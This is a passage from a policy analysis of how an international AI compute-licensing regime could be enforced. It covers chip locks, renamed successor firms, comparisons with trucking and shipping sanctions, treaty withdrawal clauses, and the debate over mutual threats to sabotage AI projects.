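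A chip could be sealed in a unit with a separate processor that enforces the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a unit. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set its rules, but according to the paper, early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Rival governments would still have to trust the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make its own processor and that the unit could lock if the two processors disagreed.

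An imperfect lock could still be useful. If a government needed a year to unlock a million chips, the other members would gain a year, compared with seven months from the illustrative cutoff of new chips.

Existing chips are a larger gap. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had a lock from tomorrow, unlocked chips would provide only about a fifth of that computing power after two years. But they would include nearly all of the 20 million or so frontier chips in the world today, which are enough to train models well beyond the current frontier. A firmware update could add locks to some of them if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips, but a developer that expected to lose its license would not care about that condition.

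### The decision moves to installation

Locked chips would make it easier to revoke a license after a violation. In the worked game, the members chose a fine because revocation would hurt them more. Permissions would remove part of that harm, since nobody would have to organise a trade embargo or persuade Taiwan to defy Washington. The members would still lose the developer's services, unless the chips could keep serving customers but not train new models. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising method, which restricts how much data groups of chips can exchange. Answering questions needs little exchange between groups, while a large training run needs a great deal. If this limit took effect when a permission expired, revocation might hurt the members less than a fine, which would make the threat of revocation credible.

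The home state would also lose its easiest form of resistance, which is to do nothing. It can protect a developer that uses ordinary chips by not enforcing the revocation, but if the chips were locked, it would have to find a way to unlock or replace them, and either would take time.

This depends on the home state having allowed the locks. In the five-step calculation, the chance of a lasting revocation was about 21% when a majority vote decided the penalty and the home state resisted. If locked chips raised the chance of execution from 30% to 95%, the total would rise to about 65%. But if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the home state would ever accept the locks, the total would fall to about 6.5%, slightly lower than with a veto.

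France, Canada and the Gulf states buy their chips from American companies, so the United States could sell them only locked chips, though they might turn to Huawei if its chips came unlocked. For those countries, the locks could make it easy to revoke a license, largely without the home state's cooperation. China can build its own chips without a lock, and the United States would have to order its own companies to install locks to which foreigners held a key. For these two countries, whose developers matter most, the locks would mainly move the dispute from when a license is revoked to when the locks are installed.

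That move still helps the enforcers. As with Goldschmidt's advance resolution, governments would agree to a rule before they knew whose developer would break it. If a government refused to allow locks on its developers' chips, the other members would see this before granting a license and know they needed another way to enforce it. They could then refuse the license or demand a large deposit while the developer still wanted something from them.

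## Could the developer carry on under a new name?

Locks on chips would not stop a developer's people and models from moving to other machines. If a regime withdrew a company's license and did nothing else, a successor entity, such as a renamed company or a state laboratory, could take over:

- The staff. A few hundred people may know how to train the company's models, and they can change employers within days.
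- The model weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can copy in about 13 minutes.
- The code and training data, which are as easy to copy.
- The chips and data centres, which the company can sell or lease.
- State funding, which the government can pay to whomever it likes.

If a license names only the company, the regime has no control over any of these. In the five-step calculation, locked chips raised the chance of a lasting revocation to about 65%. If a successor could take over the work, the chance of keeping the penalty in force would drop from 95% to 30%, and the chance of a lasting revocation would fall back to about 21%.

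### Trucking companies that came back

In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which registers American bus and truck companies that work across state lines, had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had registered again under a new identity. Until the crash, a banned company could reapply online with its old address and phone number, because the agency had no process for comparing new applicants with past offenders.

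The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later looked for other "chameleon carriers". GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012) flagged new applicants whose registration details closely matched those of an earlier company with a reason to hide, such as a severe crash, a fine or a shutdown order. The number flagged rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Over those six years, flagged applicants made up 1.7% of all applicants but 5% of the new companies that went on to have a severe crash, meaning one that killed or injured somebody.

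| New applicants, 2005–2010 | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,640 | 320,597 |
| Later had a severe crash | 996 (18%) | 18,838 (6%) |
| Later fined | 349 (6%) | 7,257 (2%) |
| Later ordered off the road | 415 (7%) | 33,760 (11%) |

Crashes involving the flagged companies killed 217 people. A match does not prove evasion, since owners also re-register after a divorce, a death or a move. But companies with a motive to hide were about twice as likely as others to match a new applicant, so innocent reasons cannot explain all the matches.

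After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began checking every new bus company and household mover before letting it operate. By May 2011 it had rejected 1,408 of 5,777 applicants. New applicants had to satisfy the agency, but once a company was operating, the agency had to prove that it was a chameleon. Officials in one region told GAO that a 2010 ruling had left the legal test unclear, and that cases that once took three to six weeks were taking six to twelve months. The fine for a first evasion was $200 to $500, and applying for operating authority cost $300.

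Of 3,002 movers that applied, 527 switched their applications to freight, which the agency did not check, and officials believed that some did so to avoid the checks. A developer could likewise move its work into any category that a licensing regime exempted, such as military research.

FMCSA extended its checks to all new applicants in 2016, according to GAO, but the problem persists. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Catching chameleons*, describes two bills in Congress aimed at repeat offenders. One, the REVOKE Act, would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain registration numbers immediately (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026).

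An AI regime could spot successors more easily than trucking regulators can. About 66,000 trucking and bus companies applied in 2010, while a regime for frontier developers might get a few applicants a year and could investigate each one. But a government might help its developer hide, and the trucking companies were mostly small businesses without that kind of help.

### Iran's renamed ships

In September 2008 the United States blacklisted Iran's state shipping line and its 123 ships for supplying Iran's weapons programmes. Iran Watch, a website of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, found that by March 2010 the line had renamed at least 80 of the ships and removed "Iran" from all 40 names that included it. Shell companies in Malta, Germany and Hong Kong became the owners on paper, and a new firm in Tehran took over managing more than half the fleet. By June 2010 the line still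 clearly owned only 46 of the 123 ships, according to a New York Times count that RFE/RL reported.

A legal expert at Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) told PBS (2011) that blacklisting ships under their new managers took so long that "we'll have time to change the place where ships are registered". The US Treasury published the new names of 71 ships in June 2010, 21 months after the original sanctions (*Summary of Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) Vessels*, 2010).

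The shipping line could not change the number that the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, gives each vessel for life. The Treasury had listed these numbers from the start, but letters of credit and other cargo papers often left them out, so a bank that checked only names could approve a payment for a banned ship. AI chips also have identity numbers, but these would help only if sellers, landlords and cloud companies had to check them.

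The sanctions worked better once other governments stopped protecting the ships. According to Iran Watch, by July 2012 no blacklisted ship flew Malta's flag, Bolivia had withdrawn its flag, and European ports were closed to the line. The fleet moved to the flags of Moldova, Sierra Leone and Tanzania and kept trading with Asia, East Africa and the Middle East. One tanker called at a Syrian port after losing its flag. About twenty ships still flew Hong Kong's flag. Small states that gained little from the arrangement gave way, but the line kept doing business wherever it had a willing partner.

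Sanctions on individual ships also miss the people who control them. C4ADS (2025), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, found a single network based in China that appeared to control more than 50 supertankers. The network began buying ships in 2019 and used them to carry Iranian oil.

### Honor and the 50% rule

Huawei responded to its blacklisting by selling its Honor phone brand in November 2020. The buyers were a group of more than 30 dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Honor kept most of its managers and more than 7,000 staff, and Huawei said it would hold no shares and have no say in running the business. By January 2021 Honor had resumed dealings with American suppliers, including the chipmaker Qualcomm, which Huawei could not do freely.

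Honor kept its people, products and brand under a new owner. In August 2021, 14 Republican members of the House asked the Commerce Department to blacklist it, arguing that the sale was a way to evade export controls. The press reported the next month that officials from four departments had split two to two. The committee that decides needs a majority to add a company to the list, so a tie leaves the company free to trade.

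In September 2025 Washington tried to make such decisions automatic. Until then, the blacklist covered a legally distinct foreign subsidiary of a listed company only if officials listed the subsidiary too. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this let listed companies deceive suppliers by setting up new foreign firms, which officials spent their time adding one by one. The new rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%. A smaller stake or a shared board member is only a warning sign that obliges the seller to look more closely. Sellers are liable even for honest mistakes, so they have to find out who owns their customers.

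The rule was in force for only six weeks before the trade truce with China, and the bureau has extended the rule's suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026)). China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations for the same two months, citing the trade talks (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)). The US government traded away a measure against evasion for something it wanted more, as it had with the ZTE ban.

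Even if the rule had been in force, it would not have covered Honor, because Huawei kept no shares. The American rule of November 2026 on rented chips would be harder to escape by selling the business, because it depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, as Morrison Foerster explains. A sale to a buyer in the same country would make no difference, but the rule also covers thousands of companies that have done nothing wrong.

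### Is a national laboratory the same developer?

Any organisation that trained above the threshold without a license would be breaking the rules, so a regime could forbid a successor to train frontier models without identifying it as one. But the regime would need a way to tell whether an organisation is a successor when deciding whether to license a new applicant and whether suppliers may sell it chips.

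Suppose the regime revokes the license of a private company with 400 researchers. The company's government then moves 300 of them to a national laboratory, along with the model weights and code. The laboratory already has 2,700 staff, its own chips and a director who never worked for the company. The company stays open and serves its old customers.

| Test | Is the laboratory a successor? | How the state could avoid the test | Who else it might catch |
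|---|---|---|---|
| Common ownership | No, because private investors own the company and the state owns the laboratory | Leave the shares where they are | If the state owned the company, every other state body |
| Common control | No, unless the company's managers run the laboratory or the state already directed the company | Appoint a new director | Unconnected firms that share a director |
| Shared staff | Yes if inspectors count the company's researchers who moved (75%); no if they count the laboratory's staff who came from the company (10%) | Spread the team over several institutions | A competitor that hires researchers after the closure |
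| Transferred assets | Yes, if inspectors can show that the weights are there | Hide the copy, or use the old model's answers to train a new one | A buyer of the company's used chips |

The 50% rule would not cover the laboratory even if the state owned both organisations, because the rule extends restrictions from a listed company to the firms that company owns, and the revoked company owns no part of the laboratory.

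Ownership and control are the easiest to check but the least useful in this case. The transfer of assets should count most, because the model weights and code give the laboratory its head start, but only inspectors with access to the laboratory could prove the transfer. Shared staff is easier to establish from outside, through publications, job changes and the testimony of colleagues who stayed behind.

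American courts have combined these tests. The federal "substantial continuity" standard, as GAO describes it, has eight factors: whether the new company has the same employees, supervisors, premises, products, name, assets and general operations as the old one, and whether it presents itself as a continuation of it. The laboratory would match on employees, products, assets and probably operations, but differ on supervisors, premises, name and how it presents itself. FMCSA officials said that they weigh the factors equally and that a case need not meet them all, so a council could defend either answer. Its members would probably split the same way they had over the revocation.

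State laws are often narrower. In New York the old company must have stopped operating before the new one began, so an owner could defeat the claim by keeping the revoked company open for its customers. Florida requires the same officers, directors and shareholders, and an owner can get round that by naming a spouse. Officials suspected that some carriers incorporated where succession was hardest to prove. Developers could do the same under an AI regime that relied on each member's company law, so the regime would need its own definition of a successor. The current American rules for carriers, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, also consider whether somebody created the new company to evade an order. That would help against the laboratory if the government had announced the transfer just after the vote, but a government that had planned ahead could have opened the laboratory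 a year earlier.

The regime could avoid much of this argument by making the applicant prove its independence, as FMCSA does with new bus companies. The laboratory would have to open its staff records and computers to inspectors or go without a license. Going without one might matter little to a laboratory with plenty of chips and a government willing to let it train illegally.

### What the remedies would cost

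The regime could attach the license to chips and data centres as well as to the company. A ban would then apply to anyone who took over the machines until inspectors cleared them, just as a renamed ship keeps its number. This would hurt landlords and cloud companies that had rented equipment to the developer in good faith. It would also lower the resale value of the chips, because a buyer such as a hospital would have to show that it had no connection with the old owner. A quick clearance procedure would limit the damage. But the ban would not apply to the national laboratory in the example, because it uses its own chips.

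Barring named managers is easier and fairer. In 2014 the US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration gave itself the power to revoke the registration of a carrier that lets people with an egregious safety record have controlling influence over it (*Patterns of Safety Violations by Motor Carrier Management*). Under a similar AI rule, other licensed developers would refuse to put the barred managers in charge for fear of losing their own licenses, and no arrests would be needed. But the national laboratory has no license to lose, so it could hire them or take their advice informally.

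If ten of the 400 researchers had ordered the illegal run, a ban on all 400 would punish 390 people who had not. It would also push them toward the state laboratory, since no licensed developer could hire them, and engineers who expected to be banned along with their bosses would be less likely to report a violation. The regime would do better to help the 390 find work with other licensed developers. The United States, the European Union and Japan did something similar in the 1990s, when they paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research.

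Inspectors could seal the weights, much as nuclear inspectors put tamper-proof seals on containers of material. A seal on a data file can show that nobody has opened that copy, but not that no other copies exist. Since copying takes minutes and a revocation would take months, sealing the weights after the vote would probably be too late. It could work if every licensee had to keep its weights at two or three monitored sites from the start of training, though a government that controlled the sites could still remove a copy by force. Customers would lose the model, and the company's investors would lose most of what they had paid for. If an appeal later cleared the company, it would get back a model that competitors had overtaken. Inspectors would also be guarding a file that many intelligence services would like to steal. Still, sealing is better than deletion, which could not be undone and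 would destroy evidence.

The fourth remedy is to hold the home state answerable for all frontier work on its territory, as certifying whole jurisdictions would. The regime would then need to prove only that someone in the country was training above the limit without a license, not that the laboratory was the old company. Only this remedy fits the example, because the state organised the transfer. It would also do the most harm to people who had no part in the transfer. If the country had three other licensed developers with 400 researchers each, suspending them all would stop 1,200 people's work and cut off the developers' customers. The other members would be even less willing to do that than to revoke one license.

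The members could instead give each country a total allowance of training runs. Suppose a country has four developers, each allowed five runs a year at the limit, for a total of 20. Revoking one license cuts the allowance to 15. If the laboratory that lost its license still carried out three runs, the other developers would have 12 to share. They would lose runs through no fault of their own, but this would give them a strong reason to press their government to close the laboratory. The members would still need to count the laboratory's runs, which would be difficult if the government called it a military project and kept inspectors out.

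## What remains if the state refuses or leaves the agreement?

A government that loses part of its country's training allowance for sheltering a successor laboratory can leave the agreement, which is simpler than hiding the laboratory's runs. It could also stay and ignore the decision. That would leave room for a settlement, but the government would be breaking rules it still accepted, whereas leaving would free it from them.

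### Leaving with notice

Most arms treaties allow members to withdraw. Under Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must tell the other members and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it does not need their approval. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have about the same notice period. The Outer Space Treaty and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons require a year's notice, and the 2017 treaty continues to bind a state that is at war when the year ends.

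Drafters can also leave out the exit clause, as in the UN Charter. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can then leave only if all the other parties consent, the parties meant to permit withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

For an agreement that caps the compute used in training, Finke recommended four months' notice in July 2026. The figure comes from a scenario:

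1. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre for them.
2. A member that sees this wants to be free of the limit in time to stay ahead.
3. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The fastest planned for a gigawatt site, about the size Finke has in mind, is 12 months.
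4. With a notice period of more than four months, the outsider might therefore start training while the limit still bound the member.

A four-month notice period is fairly short. Of 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had one of four months or less. The four-month period is based on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases, and it would have to be shorter if construction became faster.

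Finke's scenario concerns a member that an outsider threatens. It offers little evidence about how much warning other members need when a government leaves to protect its own developer, because that government already has its data centres. A revocation could also take longer than four months, as the IAEA's 15-month delay in reporting Iran suggests. A home state could give notice when inspectors first asked for a developer's logs and be out of the agreement before the members voted. It would still be responsible for violations it committed as a member, so the others could impose sanctions, but the revocation would have no force on its territory.

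### Easy and hard exits

An easy exit weakens the penalty, as the worked game illustrates. In that game, a developer lost 100 over five years from revocation, or 20 a year, and gained 30 from the violation. Suppose the home state gives notice of withdrawal on the day of the revocation and respects the revocation until the notice period ends. The developer then loses about 7 with four months' notice and 20 with a year's notice. In both cases it still gains from cheating, unless leaving also means losing benefits of membership, such as foreign chips and customers, worth more than 23 in the first case and more than 10 in the second. The threat of revocation can therefore deter a state only about as much as the threat of exclusion from the whole agreement.

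Making it hard to leave strengthens the penalty but makes governments less likely to sign. Suppose a government values membership at 6 and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will need to leave in a hurry. If it would lose 80 by being unable to leave, its expected loss is 8 and it stays out. If an easier exit reduced that loss to 20, its expected loss would be 2 and it would join. Finke expects this concern to matter a lot because governments' views of AI change quickly, and adds that a state that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. Finke would still drop the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

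Scher and colleagues would make leaving very difficult. Their draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or permanently disable every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, along with its advanced chipmaking equipment. They acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in past treaties. They also suggest that worried members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

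A government leaving the agreement to protect its developer would be unlikely to surrender the developer's chips first. The clause would mainly put such a government in breach from the day it refused and give the other members a reason to consider the draft's final measures.

### What Article XII permits

Both of MIRI's drafts contain an Article XII on "Protective Actions". It applies to members, former members and states that never joined. If there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to, any member may act. The article sets out an order:

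1. Except in emergencies, members first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
2. As a last resort, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips, or disable or destroy AI hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, spare civilians where practical, and not serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government.
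3. The member publishes a statement, at once or as soon as security permits, that names its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
4. It stops when the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, when the target gives up its chips or equipment, or when the member itself decides that the threat has passed.
5. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise a member that used force without need or out of proportion.

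The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms. That promise does not bind the country under attack if it has left or never joined.

A member does not need a vote before using force. In the version with a two-member council, the review afterwards would probably need consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against its own attack. In the version published by If Anyone Builds It, the council also reports its review to a conference of all members, which would at least expose a bad decision to criticism.

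The legal basis is disputable too. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack. Many governments deny that this right covers a danger that may be years away. Scher and colleagues reply that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides. They put the threat in writing to make it clearer and limit its abuse.

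Article XII also fits a ban on superintelligence better than a licensing regime. Members of a licensing regime would have agreed that frontier training is acceptable up to a limit, so few people would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over a training run three times the limit.

### Mutual threats of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to make such threats without any treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In 2025 they argued that states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival projects. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The argument has four steps:

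1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate even nuclear-armed rivals.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise of restraint, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They would be able to damage it, because frontier data centres are large and hard to hide, AI companies have weak security, and few suppliers can make the chips.
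4. A government that expects sabotage will not attempt to build superintelligence alone.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), sabotage would start with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks and then to strikes on data centres. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens inside them.

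*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from MIRI, describes the threat of sabotage as a possible default if governments agree on nothing else, and suggests that this threat could lead them to police their own developers. A home state might then stop a reckless company without a council vote.

### Objections and replies

The threat needs a red line, a point at which sabotage would begin. Hendrycks has proposed the moment when thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this moment comes very late and would be hard for a foreign government to observe. Companies hand over research to AI gradually, so each step may look too small to justify an attack. Governments could demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but MIRI calls this circular, because without inspections they could not tell when to carry out the threat.

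Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never specified how severe, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. Governments can clarify what they will not tolerate through talks and through early, minor sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react.

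That reply is reasonable for large and obvious projects but weaker for the slow growth of automated research inside a company. A license that limits training compute would help here, because inspectors can check the limit long before anyone builds superintelligence. MIRI likewise wants to set the red lines earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of computing power.

Another objection is that sabotage might not stop the project. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could build underground, spread training over many sites or rebuild what it lost. MIRI adds that a developer whose training run is corrupted can restore an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of a developer's chips at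 the start of a 70-day training run, the run would take about 79 days.

Poor visibility could also cause attacks by mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American analysts who see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They could also miss a new training method that needs few chips. A government that fears it will be attacked may decide to attack first.

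Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that it is hard to bury. Protecting it would also take time and money away from research, and a state that did so while refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They regard mistaken attacks as a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposals. That is a fair point, but a doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could still make such mistakes more common.

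Analysts at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised a different objection, that a country that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses the project anyway, so it may as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods. A licensing regime offers a better answer, because a developer that stopped at the limit would keep its license, chips and customers.

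### Attacking a nuclear power

Wildeford and Delaney consider escalation the biggest weakness of threatening sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that, they would ignore the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself the aggressive act, and that views on what justifies sabotage will change as officials understand the stakes better.

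Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the American case:

- a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- a 60% chance that it would then attack severely enough to delay American development by at least six months;
- a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that such threats would slow AI by six months or more. A license breach would usually frighten a rival much less, and if the first figure were 10% instead of 70%, the result would be under 4%.

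The record mostly supports caution about using force. According to *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities during its 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and against Venezuela in January 2026. Neither Iran nor Venezuela has nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers do sometimes attack each other's territory, as India and Pakistan did with missiles and drones in May 2025, but they stopped after four days and had not been trying to destroy an industry.

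Covert sabotage is a credible threat against a nuclear-armed state, but it may only slow the developer by weeks or months. An air strike on the developer's data centres could do far more damage, but the threat of one is hard to believe unless the attacker thinks its own survival is at stake. Revocation involves the same trade-off between severity and credibility.

Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as "scaffolding" for agreements, because wary rivals would not accept limits unless they could detect and stop violations. Fear of sabotage could persuade governments to join a licensing regime, since inspections are preferable to sabotage. But if a member sabotaged a licensed developer, it would be because the regime had not found a violation, or had found one and failed to stop it.

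Sabotage and licensing also require different levels of data-centre security. One measure Delaney lists for people who want MAIM to work is to keep American data centres below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look in and interfere. Licensing would require the best security available, because anyone who stole a model could use it without a license. Inspectors would also collect the locations of a country's chips, which would help anyone planning an attack, so a state that expected sabotage might never admit them.

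Some analysts would instead make states less afraid of a rival's lead. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and also relies on resilience. A country that could withstand a rival's temporary lead would have less reason to attack when the rival left an agreement, and less reason to pay to enforce one.

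### Carrying on without a member

A refusal need not lead to force or end the agreement. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, the United States stopped sharing some of the information the treaty required. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, and the treaty stayed in force until it expired in February 2026.

The Paris climate agreement has survived two American withdrawals, and no other country has left. But compliance among the remaining members has been poor. They were due to submit new plans for cutting emissions by February 2025, and by September only 57 of the 194 parties had done so. A country that leaves an AI agreement may also overtake everyone who stayed, whereas leaving the Paris agreement adds only that country's own emissions.

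How long an AI agreement could last would depend on who left. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, the next country would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. The remaining members could therefore tolerate a French departure for some time, but hardly an American or Chinese one.

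Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if one state's serious breach radically changes the position of all the other members, any of them may suspend its own obligations. Breaching a limit on frontier AI would probably have this effect, since each member accepts the limit on the understanding that its rivals do too.

When a state refuses or leaves an agreement, the limits can end for everyone or loosen for the remaining members. Naval treaties provide an example of each. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from one power ended the limits for all of them. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The United States, Britain and France then signed a successor that limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy did not accept the rule by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose. In 1938 the three governments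 also raised the maximum size of battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons because they suspected Japan of building larger ones. These looser limits remained until the war ended them soon afterwards.

An AI agreement could include a similar clause. Suppose the agreement limits each training run to 10^26 operations, and a state leaves so that its developer can use three times that. The remaining members could raise their own limit to 3 × 10^26, keep their inspectors, and lower the limit again if the state returned. If they abandoned the limit instead, a developer with a million chips could soon train a model with thirty times the old limit.

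To match the departed state's training runs, the members would need to know how large those runs were, and the regime's inspectors would probably have left. Satellites might show that the developer had about a million chips running, but not whether they were doing one enormous training run or serving customers. If the members assumed the worst, they would raise their limit thirtyfold in response to a threefold violation, and their own developers would have a strong incentive to encourage that assumption. The departed state could prevent this by letting inspectors keep measuring its training runs.
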